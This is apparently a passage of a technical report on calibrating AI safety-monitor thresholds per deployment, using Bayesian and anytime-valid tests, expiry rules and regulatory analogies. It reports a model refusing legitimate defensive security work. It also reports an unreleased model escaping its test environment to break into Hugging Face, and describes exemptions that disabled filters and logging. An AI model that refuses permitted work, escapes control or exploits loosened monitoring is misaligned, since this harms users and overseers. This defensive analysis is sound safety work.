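A provider should calculate these figures before adopting the rule, much as drug companies calculate how often a planned trial would reach the wrong conclusion. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that companies can calibrate some Bayesian designs to traditional error-rate targets. If 9% is too high for a deployment with a 20% miss rate, the provider can lower the tolerance or ask for more local cases.

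### A prior for the proposed threshold

The prior has to describe miss rates at the threshold the customer requests, not at the default. Suppose the pool's miss rates at the default follow Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 5%. The probability of a miss rate above 15% is then 0.85^19, or 4.6%, which is already within the tolerance. A provider that mistakenly used this prior would approve the looser threshold for any customer without examining a single harmful case from that customer's traffic.

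If the provider has stored the scores of past harmful cases, it can count how many in each deployment fall below the proposed threshold. It needs cases that reviewers found by random sampling, not just those that set off alarms.

The next table shows how the decision changes with the prior, still with a 15% limit and a 5% tolerance.

| Prior | Prior mean | Mean after five catches | Chance of exceeding 15% after five catches | Catches needed without a miss |
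|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 4% | 2% | 0 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 7% | 10% | 10 |
| Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 8% | 11% | 11 |
| Beta(4, 36) | 10% | 9% | 9% | 11 |
| Beta(3, 17) | 15% | 12% | 28% | 21 |
| Beta(4, 16) | 20% | 16% | 50% | 31 |

The three priors with a mean of 10% range in weight from 10 cases to 40, but the weight hardly matters. The mean matters much more. With a prior mean of 15%, the help desk would need 21 catches, more than the 19 it would need if the provider ignored the pool.

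The choice of comparison group can therefore decide the outcome. If small deployments have higher miss rates than large ones, a request to loosen the threshold could pass under a prior from the whole pool but fail under a prior from small deployments. A provider that doesn't know which group the help desk resembles should loosen the threshold only if the request passes under both.

### Why tightening can rest on weaker evidence

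Tightening a threshold can't raise the miss rate, so if the provider tightens one by mistake, the result is extra false alarms. The provider will notice these quickly, because the alarm rate rises and customers complain, and it can reverse the change before much damage is done. The provider may not notice a mistaken loosening for months, and reversing it doesn't undo the harm already done.

Evidence from the default threshold is also more useful for tightening than for loosening. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) studies when a good record for one system supports claims about a modified version. One of its examples adds an independent safety monitor that can trigger the protective action by itself. The new system fails only where the old one would have failed, so the old record supports the new system too. Similarly, a tighter threshold catches every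 harmful case that the default catches. If the monitor caught all 59 harmful cases at the default, it would also catch them at any tighter threshold, but it could miss any number of them at a looser one.

The provider can therefore tighten a threshold whenever doing so lowers the expected loss, without first showing that the miss rate is too high. Suppose the monitor misses three of the five known harmful cases in a deployment at the default threshold. With the Beta(1, 19) prior, the estimated miss rate is 16%, and the probability that it exceeds 15% is about 50%. This evidence is far from proof, but it may justify a tighter threshold.

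Whether it is enough depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the tighter threshold would halve the miss rate from 16% to 8% and double the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%. For two deployments with 10,000 conversations a month, the monthly effects would be:

| | 5 harmful conversations | 100 harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Misses prevented | 0.4 | 8 |
| Extra false alarms | 100 | 99 |
| Extra false alarms per miss prevented | 250 | 12 |

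The second deployment has a strong case for tightening. Tightening the first would be justified only if the provider considered one miss worse than 250 false alarms.

Too much tightening blocks legitimate work and teaches people to ignore warnings. It may also affect some groups of users more than others if their ordinary requests get higher scores.

An asymmetric rule can also let chance push thresholds steadily in one direction. Suppose 200 deployments all have a true miss rate of 5%, and each has five known harmful cases. About 45 would show at least one miss by chance. A provider that tightened the threshold after any miss would do so needlessly in all 45, and might then require 11 catches without a miss before relaxing any of them.

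To limit this, the provider should base the decision on the combined estimate, which for one miss in five is only 8% under the Beta(1, 19) prior. It should also apply the strict test only to thresholds looser than the default. A tightened deployment should be able to return to the default once the evidence no longer favours the tighter setting.

### Separate standards for allowing and refusing

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that can apply different standards to tightening and loosening. A language model turns occasional user reports of mistakes into general policies in plain English, each of which recommends allowing or refusing a type of request. The system then counts how often later cases support or contradict each policy.

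With s supporting and c contradicting cases, a policy's accuracy has the posterior distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). The system uses a low quantile of this distribution as its confidence in the policy. At the 5% quantile, a policy with one supporting case and no contradictions gets a confidence of 22%, while one with 20 supporting cases and no contradictions gets 87%, although both have a raw accuracy of 100%. The system consults a policy only if its confidence reaches a set level, and an operator can set a higher level for policies that allow requests than for policies that refuse them. If no stored guidance applies, the system uses the original guardrail's decision.

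Kim and colleagues tested the system in simulated deployments on three benchmarks. When they flipped 20% of the reported labels, the system with its confidence requirement had an average F1 score of 0.917. The average fell to 0.883 when the system judged policies by raw accuracy instead, and to 0.854 when it used every policy. The original guardrail averaged 0.818. With correct labels, the confidence requirement made little difference to the average score, so it seems to help mainly by limiting the influence of wrong reports.

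F1 doesn't show whether the remaining errors were misses or false alarms, and these comparisons didn't test whether different standards for allowing and refusing improve safety. The simulation also included reports of both kinds of mistake, whereas real users seldom report harm that the monitor missed. Finally, the confidence requirement covers only general policies. Where similar cases have conflicting labels, the system also writes narrower local rules and passes them to the guardrail with their counts, however few cases support them. A provider that follows the asymmetric rule would want a minimum amount of evidence for any local rule that allows requests.

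### Conservative Bayesian inference

The Beta(2, 18) prior specifies how likely every possible miss rate is, from 0% to 100%. A provider with 200 well-measured deployments can check it against data, but one with ten can't. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same problem, since they may believe that a system is good without being able to justify a full distribution.

In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then reports the result from the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that when failures are rare, this is safer than picking a convenient prior, because the data are too weak to correct unjustified assumptions.

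Suppose a provider is willing to say only that the miss rate is at most ε with probability θ, where ε is below the limit L. After n catches without a miss, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above L. There the miss rate breaks the limit, but a clean record is still as likely as it can be. The probability that the miss rate is within the limit is then at least

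θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n].

The table shows how many clean catches the provider needs to raise this probability to 95% when L is 15%.

| What the provider is willing to assume | Catches needed |
|---|---|
| The full Beta(2, 18) prior | 11 |
| A 58% chance that the miss rate is at most 10% | 46 |
| An 80% chance that the miss rate is at most 15% | No number is enough |
| A 90% chance that the miss rate is at most 5% | 7 |

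The second and third assumptions are both true of Beta(2, 18), but each leaves out most of what that distribution specifies. Under the third assumption, the miss rate could be exactly 15% or just above it. A clean record is almost equally likely either way, so the probability never rises above 80%.

The requirement of 46 catches is also higher than the 19 that local data alone required, because the two tests measure different things. After 19 catches with no misses, the provider knows that a monitor with a 15% miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. The probability that this monitor's miss rate is below 15% also depends on how common bad deployments are, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

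Strong prior evidence can reduce the testing needed, even in the worst case. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. A standard statistical test required 275 million miles. The conservative method required 69 million if the assessor was already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than people, but 476 million if the assessor was only 10% confident.

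Salako and colleagues also asked how much a good record in one city should count in another, which resembles using one deployment's record to judge the next. Suppose the cars have driven the 69 million miles in the first city. An assessor who is certain that the second city is no more dangerous needs no further driving there. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million more miles, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. That is more than the 69 million needed to assess the second city from scratch, because that assessment would start with a direct belief that the cars were safe there. A provider that relies on the similarity between a help desk and a hospital should therefore have good evidence for it. They warn that choosing whichever form of prior belief gives the best result is "an unethical and dangerous practice".

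A prior that is cautious for one question can be optimistic for another. The least favourable prior above puts no probability on miss rates far beyond 15%, so a provider that used it to predict the number of misses could badly underestimate it. The formula also assumes independent cases. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. It also shows that the method approaches ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

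*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), a later paper by the same two researchers, applies the method to a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned move or intervenes. It examines how an assessor should respond when a monitor with a clean record makes its first error. If the log shows only that an error occurred, enough further successes can restore 95% confidence in the monitor's overall accuracy. But if the log also shows whether the error was a false alarm or a miss, an assessor with the same prior beliefs may never regain that confidence. Under those beliefs, an accurate monitor might almost never make that kind of error, so a single one is strong evidence that the monitor is not accurate. Confidence can recover if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of error. A less detailed log can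 therefore make a monitor look more reliable than the full record would, so a provider should log misses and false alarms separately.

For the help desk, a prior estimated from 200 deployments is probably sound enough to use directly. The worst-case calculation is still a useful check because the gap between 11 and 46 catches shows how much the approval depends on the exact shape of the prior. A provider with only a few deployments should give the worst-case figure more weight.

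### Thresholds for nested groups

So far the provider has considered one deployment at a time. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for many nested groups at once. Its models answer multiple-choice questions but decline when an uncertainty score is too high. Declining corresponds to a monitor flagging a case, and answering corresponds to letting it through. The thresholds are meant to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 10% in every group, with 95% confidence.

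The method works as follows:

1. Arrange the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below, and difficulty levels within each subject at the bottom. Each group is a node of the tree.
2. Remove any group with fewer than 30 calibration cases.
3. Divide the 5% chance of failure equally among the remaining nodes. With five nodes, each gets 1%.
4. Starting at the bottom, find the loosest threshold for each node at which an exact upper bound on the error rate is at most 10%. If no threshold qualifies, leave the node without one.
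5. Calibrate each higher node only on the questions that the nodes below it didn't answer.
6. For a new question, try the most specific threshold first. If the question fails it, or if there isn't one, try the next broader threshold. Decline only if every threshold rejects the question.

Salem and colleagues first showed why a single threshold can fail. They calibrated one on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions from the ARC Challenge benchmark, then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. For one model, Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, this never happened. They had defined difficulty by the same score they used for the threshold, which could have exaggerated the problem. When they used another model's score instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials.

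The next test applied the full method to ARC Challenge without changing the mix. For two of the three models, the error rate never exceeded 10% in 500 trials, though that result is consistent with a true chance of exceeding it of up to about 0.6%. But the share of questions the models answered fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a harder benchmark, the method either made the models decline every question or failed to keep every group within the limit.

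Most of the improvement seems to come from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues tightened a single threshold until the model answered the same share of questions as under their full method. This protected the worst-off group about equally well in five of six comparisons, and the full method did better in the sixth. They had to run the full method first to know what share to match, so its main practical advantage is that it finds a safe setting automatically. They also warn that groups with higher error rates will get fewer answers, and recommend tracking the share of questions answered in each group.

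The 30-case minimum is too low for the method's own guarantee. By the earlier formula for a clean record, a single node with the whole 5% needs 29 error-free cases for a 10% limit. With five nodes, each has only 1%, so

n ≥ log(0.01)/log(0.9) ≈ 43.7,

and each node needs 44. With 30 error-free cases, the bound is still 14%. A group with between 30 and 43 cases therefore stays in the tree and takes a share of the 5%, although it can never qualify for a threshold. This probably didn't affect the ARC results, since each difficulty level had nearly 200 calibration questions.

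A safety monitor would also need a different error measure. The method limits the share of errors among the cases it lets through, but when harm is rare, that share is tiny even for a monitor that never raises an alarm. The provider would instead have to calibrate on harmful cases and limit the share of them that the monitor misses. For a 10% limit, each node would need 44 harmful cases.

The method's last step creates another problem for a provider that wants to tighten one deployment. Suppose a school's local threshold flags scores of 0.3 or more, while the global threshold flags scores of 0.5 or more. A message that scores 0.4 fails the local test, but the method then applies the global threshold and lets the message through. Salem and colleagues partly account for this by calibrating broader thresholds on the leftover cases, but a looser global threshold can still override a stricter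 local one.

The provider should use a single threshold for each deployment. Once it approves a local threshold, that threshold replaces the default, and any case the local threshold flags stays flagged even if the default would not flag it. Flagging a case whenever any threshold does would also fix the school's problem, but it would cancel every approved loosening, because the default would still flag the cases that the loosening was meant to let through.

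### The complete rule

Even a correct rule will approve some bad requests. If 200 deployments each passed with exactly a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, about ten would exceed it. Dividing the 5% tolerance among all 200, as Salem and colleagues do with their nodes, would raise the help desk's requirement from 11 clean catches to 48, which few small deployments could meet.

A fixed minimum level of protection, or floor, is an easier way to limit the damage. The provider sets the loosest threshold that any deployment may use and lists the kinds of request that the monitor must always flag, such as help with poisoning a person. It bases both on pooled evidence and on how severe the harm could be, and no local data can override them. The floor also makes up for a weakness of the miss rate, which counts a minor violation and a potential death equally. The help desk's five harmful conversations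 may not include any of the most dangerous kind, so catching all five is little evidence that the monitor would catch those.

In the pseudocode below, a higher threshold flags fewer cases.

```
choose_threshold(default, proposed, loosest_allowed):

    if proposed > loosest_allowed:            # the floor
        return default

    if proposed > default:                    # loosening
        for each plausible prior for miss rates
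        at the proposed threshold:
            update it with independent local harmful cases
            if P(miss rate > 15%) > 5%:
                return default
        if value of fewer false alarms
           > expected cost of extra misses:
            return proposed

    if proposed < default:                    # tightening
        if expected value of fewer misses
           > cost of extra false alarms:
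            return proposed

    return default

for each case:
    flag it if it belongs to an always-flag category
    or its score >= the chosen threshold
```

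## Approving, reviewing and withdrawing a local calibration

The decision rule applies to one threshold and one set of cases at one time. But a customer whose request fails will collect more cases and ask again, and a threshold that suits the help desk in March may not suit it in September. The provider therefore needs a procedure that covers a local setting from the first request to the return to the default.

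### From request to approval

Anyone who notices a misfit can propose a change, including the customer, the provider's support staff and its safety team. Whoever approves it should not also be responsible for keeping the customer's business. Before anyone looks at new results, the proposal should specify the exact threshold, the monitor version, the prior and the number of harmful cases that will decide whether the change is made.

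Suppose random reviews find six more harmful conversations at the help desk, and the monitor catches them all at the looser threshold. That threshold also flags only 4 of the 400 harmless conversations instead of 12. The request now passes, and the provider keeps this record:

| Item | Default threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (95% interval) | 3% (1.6–5.2%) | 1% (0.3–2.5%) |
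| Misses among 11 harmful conversations | 0 | 0 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate, local data only | 24% | 24% |
| Prior for the miss rate | Not needed | Beta(2, 18), from the pool |
| Local weight | Not needed | 11/31, or 0.35 |
| Chance that the miss rate exceeds 15% | Not needed | 4.8% |

A later reviewer can see from the local weight that about two-thirds of the miss-rate estimate comes from other deployments. If the provider discovers that the prior was too optimistic, it can find and recalculate every approval that relied on that prior.

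Before switching, the provider should test the looser threshold alongside the default. The default still decides what happens to each conversation, while the log records what the looser threshold would have done. At the help desk, this gives reviewers about 200 extra conversations a month to read, and any harmful one among them is one that the default caught and the looser threshold would have missed. Reviewers also need to read randomly chosen conversations to find harm that both thresholds miss.

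A silent trial leaves the default in force, so it exposes nobody to extra harm but also can't show how people will react to the change. For example, an attacker who would move to a weakly monitored deployment has no reason to do so during the trial.

### Repeated checks

Suppose the true miss rate at the proposed threshold is exactly 15%, the provider's limit. If the provider runs an exact test on local data alone, once, at a sample size chosen in advance, the monitor passes at most 5% of the time. That 5% bound no longer holds if the provider repeats the test after every new harmful case and approves the change the first time it passes. The test can first pass after 19 cases with no misses, 30 with one, 40 with two, and so on.

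| Harmful cases so far | Chance that the monitor has passed at least once |
|---|---|
| 19 | 5% |
| 30 | 7% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 14% |

Rechecking a monitor until it passes gives it another chance to pass by luck each time. With no limit on the number of checks, it would eventually pass.

Under the Bayesian rule, by contrast, if the prior is right, on average no more than 5% of approved deployments exceed the limit, however often the provider checks. But repeated checks still make a bad deployment more likely to pass. A deployment that misses 20% of harmful cases has a 9% chance of catching all of its first 11, and a 13% chance of passing at some point in its first 49. If the prior is too optimistic, the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

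Anytime-valid tests solve this problem by setting a standard that allows for every possible check. One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. The provider multiplies the score by 0.95/0.85 (about 1.12) each time the monitor catches a harmful case, and by 0.05/0.15 (one third) each time it misses one. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a 5% miss rate divided by its probability at a 15% miss rate.

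If the true miss rate is 15%, the expected factor for the next case is

0.85 × (0.95/0.85) + 0.15 × (0.05/0.15) = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. At higher miss rates it tends to shrink. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to one in 20. The provider can look after every case and approve as soon as it does.

| Misses | Cases needed with one planned check | Cases needed with the running score |
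|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 27 |
| 1 | 30 | 38 |
| 2 | 40 | 49 |

At a base rate of 1 in 2,000, finding the eight extra cases in the first row means reviewing about 16,000 more conversations. Those cases let the provider continue after an early miss without starting again or pretending that it had planned a larger sample.

The provider has to fix the 5% in advance. If it had assumed a perfect monitor instead, 19 catches without a miss would be enough, but a single miss would multiply the score by zero, and the deployment could never pass. The test also assumes that cases are independent.

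### Changes that add up

A series of changes can do more damage than any one of them. Suppose the provider allows each change to raise the miss rate by at most two percentage points, and always compares the new threshold with the current one. A deployment that starts with a 5% miss rate could reach 15% after five changes, even though every change met the standard.

A company shows that its new drug is not much worse than the existing one, and the new drug then becomes the comparison for the next. After several rounds, an approved drug could be considerably worse than the first. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this bio-creep. The same can happen to a medical algorithm or a safety monitor that its developer updates repeatedly.

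Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose the provider approves a change whenever none of 59 harmful cases falls between the old and new thresholds. A change that adds two percentage points to the miss rate has a 30% chance of passing. If customers propose ten such changes one after another, about three will pass and the miss rate will rise by about six points.

To prevent this, the provider should compare every proposal with the original default and set a limit on the total change. It should also count rejected proposals, since a threshold that passes on the tenth attempt has weaker support than one that passes on the first.

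A provider that continuously recalibrates a deployment's probabilities can get a different kind of protection by keeping both the default calibration and a local one and blending their predictions. It uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to whichever calibration has predicted the labels better so far. The usual measure of error here is log loss, which for each case is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

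Let u be the starting weight on the default. The blend always gives the observed labels at least u times the probability that the default gives them, so

total log loss of the blend ≤ total log loss of the default + log(1/u).

If u is 0.9, the blend's total loss can exceed the default's by at most 0.11, however many cases it handles. This is small, since a single prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69. The blend's total loss can also exceed the local calibration's by at most log(10), or 2.3, so the blend can still improve on the default if the local calibration is much better.

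This guarantee covers only the labelled cases, so it can't protect against biased labels. It also applies to the total loss, and harmless cases may contribute far more to that total than harmful ones. A blend could therefore meet the guarantee and still miss more harmful cases at a fixed threshold. The blend is better suited to producing the probabilities that reviewers use to sort alarms than to deciding which cases to flag.

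### Planned changes to medical software

Regulators of medical software can already approve changes in advance. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. Once the regulator authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) separates global changes, which the manufacturer makes in the same way on every device, from local ones, which depend on a particular clinic or patient. The manufacturer should state which local factors or conditions justify a local change. If software makes changes automatically, it may help to limit how far they can go.

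The FDA's current edition of the guidance (2025), which isn't binding, replaced that version in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that manufacturers should still specify whether a change is global or local. A change that falls outside the plan or fails its tests needs a new submission.

The 2024 edition also describes a partial safeguard against bio-creep. US manufacturers can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer has to compare its new device with the version from before those changes. But once the FDA clears the changed device in a later submission, that device can serve as the comparison, so the baseline can still move.

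In August 2026, regulators from several countries published common principles in IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The document calls for quantitative, statistically sound acceptance criteria and a mechanism that stops any change that fails them. Manufacturers should assess the combined effect of all their changes as well as each one separately, and consider how local and global changes interact. Some countries may not allow local changes at all.

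The document sets no numerical limits, so a monitor's provider can't use it to decide what miss rate to accept. But the provider could adopt the same structure. Its plan for the help desk might allow a looser threshold only for questions about animal drug doses, only down to the floor, and only while the help desk serves veterinary staff and pet owners. If the help desk opened to the general public, the approval would no longer apply.

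### Expiry and return to the default

Every local setting should have an expiry date. If a deployment has five harmful conversations a month, a setting that lasts three months can miss at most about 15 before someone has to justify it again. The limit assumes that the base rate stays the same, so the provider should choose a shorter period for a deployment with more harmful traffic or more severe harms.

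An exemption at Anthropic shows why a date is necessary. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people used them and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, many of which lacked adequate screening, had vetted these people.

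A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. An expiry date would have given someone a reason to reconsider the exemption well before eleven months had passed. The case also shows that an exception to blocking should never switch off logging, because without logs, reviewers can't estimate what got through.

Some events should end an approval before its expiry date:

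- The provider changes the monitor.
- The customer changes its product or the people who use it.
- The monitor misses a case of an especially dangerous kind.
- The random reviews stop, or the customer's labels no longer agree with independent ones.
- Misses accumulate faster than the approved rate would explain.

The monitor will change often. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, quotes an August 2026 policy in which Anthropic promises to update its classifiers regularly. After an update, a score of 0.6 may not mean what it did before, so the old local threshold has no evidence behind it. If the provider has kept the labelled conversations, it can score them again with the new monitor and rerun the test. Otherwise, the deployment should return to the default while the provider collects new cases.

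For the last event on the list, the provider can use a running score in the other direction, doubling it after every miss and multiplying it by 0.7/0.85, or about 0.82, after every catch. If the true miss rate is 15% or lower, this score has at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 4. The standard is weaker than the one for approval because a mistaken return to the default only brings back some false alarms.

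The score reaches 4 if the first two harmful cases are both missed. But if the true miss rate is 30%, it will take about 20 harmful cases on average to reach 4. At the help desk, that would take at least four months, even if reviewers found every harmful conversation. The expiry date would usually come first, so this test can't replace it.

### Exceptions for verified customers

Some AI providers already grant exceptions to their safeguards, but for different reasons. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes the company's cybersecurity safeguards for approved security professionals. It has three tiers:

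| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test security, exploit development | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks to test critical infrastructure | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

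Applicants prove who they are and describe their work. An individual may need to show a passport and take a live selfie, while a testing firm can show an accreditation or credit for a recently discovered vulnerability. Approval covers one organisation's internal work, and the organisation must apply separately to serve customers. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are forbidden in every tier, like the always-flag categories in the decision rule.

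Helton compares the programme to banks' checks on their customers in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. In both, approval depends on who the applicant is and what it does. Anthropic does not publish a false-positive rate that would entitle a customer to an exception, a miss rate that would rule out an exception, or an end date for access. It can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

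Anthropic (2026) told a customer in a September email that the programme's approved users can report a suspected false alarm by submitting the blocked request through a form, and that staff will review that specific block. These reports could help improve the safeguards but, like other complaints, they can't reveal requests that should have been blocked but weren't.

An exception based on identity can still make sense, because verification can reduce the base rate of harmful conversations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful among ordinary customers and the monitor misses 20% of those, which is 200 misses in a million conversations. If verified customers have one harmful conversation in 10,000, the provider could let the miss rate rise to 60% and have 60 misses in a million. With the miss rate tripled, the exception still leads to fewer misses per million conversations than the default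 does for ordinary customers, as long as verification cuts the base rate to less than a third of the ordinary rate.

This argument fails if someone else gets into a verified account. A 2025 Anthropic safeguards report lists exploiting exemptions for trusted users as one route to misuse. Identity checks also don't help the veterinary help desk. Nobody doubts that its staff are vets, and many of its harmless questions come from pet owners whom the provider cannot verify.

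Measured error rates instead show whether the monitor works well on a deployment's traffic. A provider could use verification to decide who may request a looser threshold, and local evidence to decide whether to approve the request. Microsoft's severity filters, described earlier, involve a third kind of permission, since every customer can adjust them within limits.

### When the provider can't see the data

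A local calibration needs labelled conversations, but some customers don't want the provider's staff to read theirs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system for organisations such as banks and hospitals. The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account, where automated systems look for signs of misuse over a rolling period. The customer's own staff investigate any alarms.

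Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that many firms objected to who would review their data, since only trained and cleared staff may see some of it. More than 100 customers helped with the design, but they were self-selected large buyers whose views may not represent those of smaller ones.

The system entered public beta in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that each alarm creates a case file with no prompts or responses in it. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's staff can read the conversations.

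These options change who holds and reviews the data but, according to Anthropic, not how the model behaves, so they aren't local calibrations. They would make local calibrations harder to approve, though, because the provider couldn't label a random sample, check the customer's labels against its own or rescore old conversations after an update. All the evidence for a looser threshold would come from the customer, who would benefit from it.

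An independent reviewer with permission to work inside the customer's systems could solve this. The reviewer would label a random sample and send the provider only the counts, which are all the decision rule needs. Without such a reviewer, the provider should accept the customer's word as grounds for tightening the calibration, but not for loosening it.

The Cyber Verification Program, by contrast, normally requires customers to let Anthropic keep their data to monitor for misuse, although organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this for internal work.

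### How much control customers should have

Security teams have made the strongest case for giving customers more control. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group, Talos, is named for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as explaining how a piece of malware operates. Defenders may not have that time during an attack.

Bianco's main example is an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model with fewer restrictions. The switch delayed the company's response, and most organisations don't have the expertise to change models so quickly.

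Attackers, by contrast, can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco argues that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability, so defenders increasingly accept restrictions without getting a better model. Security teams should therefore track how often their models refuse, keep an alternative ready and seek "operational sovereignty", meaning the final say over what their AI may do.

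If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, blocking the request prevents less harm, so the misses that a looser threshold allows matter less. But this argument holds only for requests that the open models handle just as well. It is weakest for the most advanced models, which also have the tightest safeguards.

However, the customer doesn't bear all the harm when the monitor misses something. Pogorelec describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Those organisations had no say in how the attackers' AI provider set its monitor.

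In the earlier help desk calculation, loosening the threshold was worthwhile only if a miss was less than 200 times as bad as a false alarm. A customer that bears only a tenth of the damage from a miss would accept the change even if a miss were almost 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Such a customer could be honest and still choose a threshold much too loose for everyone else.

Refusal rates can't settle this dispute, because they measure only how often the safeguards block requests. A high rate could result from many false alarms or from an attacker using the company's account. A local threshold might not have helped Hugging Face either, since a model can refuse a request that no monitor has flagged.

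Still, a provider can reduce the safety penalty while keeping the final say. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, which is too slow for a team already under attack. A provider could approve an emergency setting in advance, for named staff and a few kinds of defensive work. The team would switch it on during an incident, and it would expire after a few days. All use would be logged, and every conversation that the default would have blocked would be reviewed.
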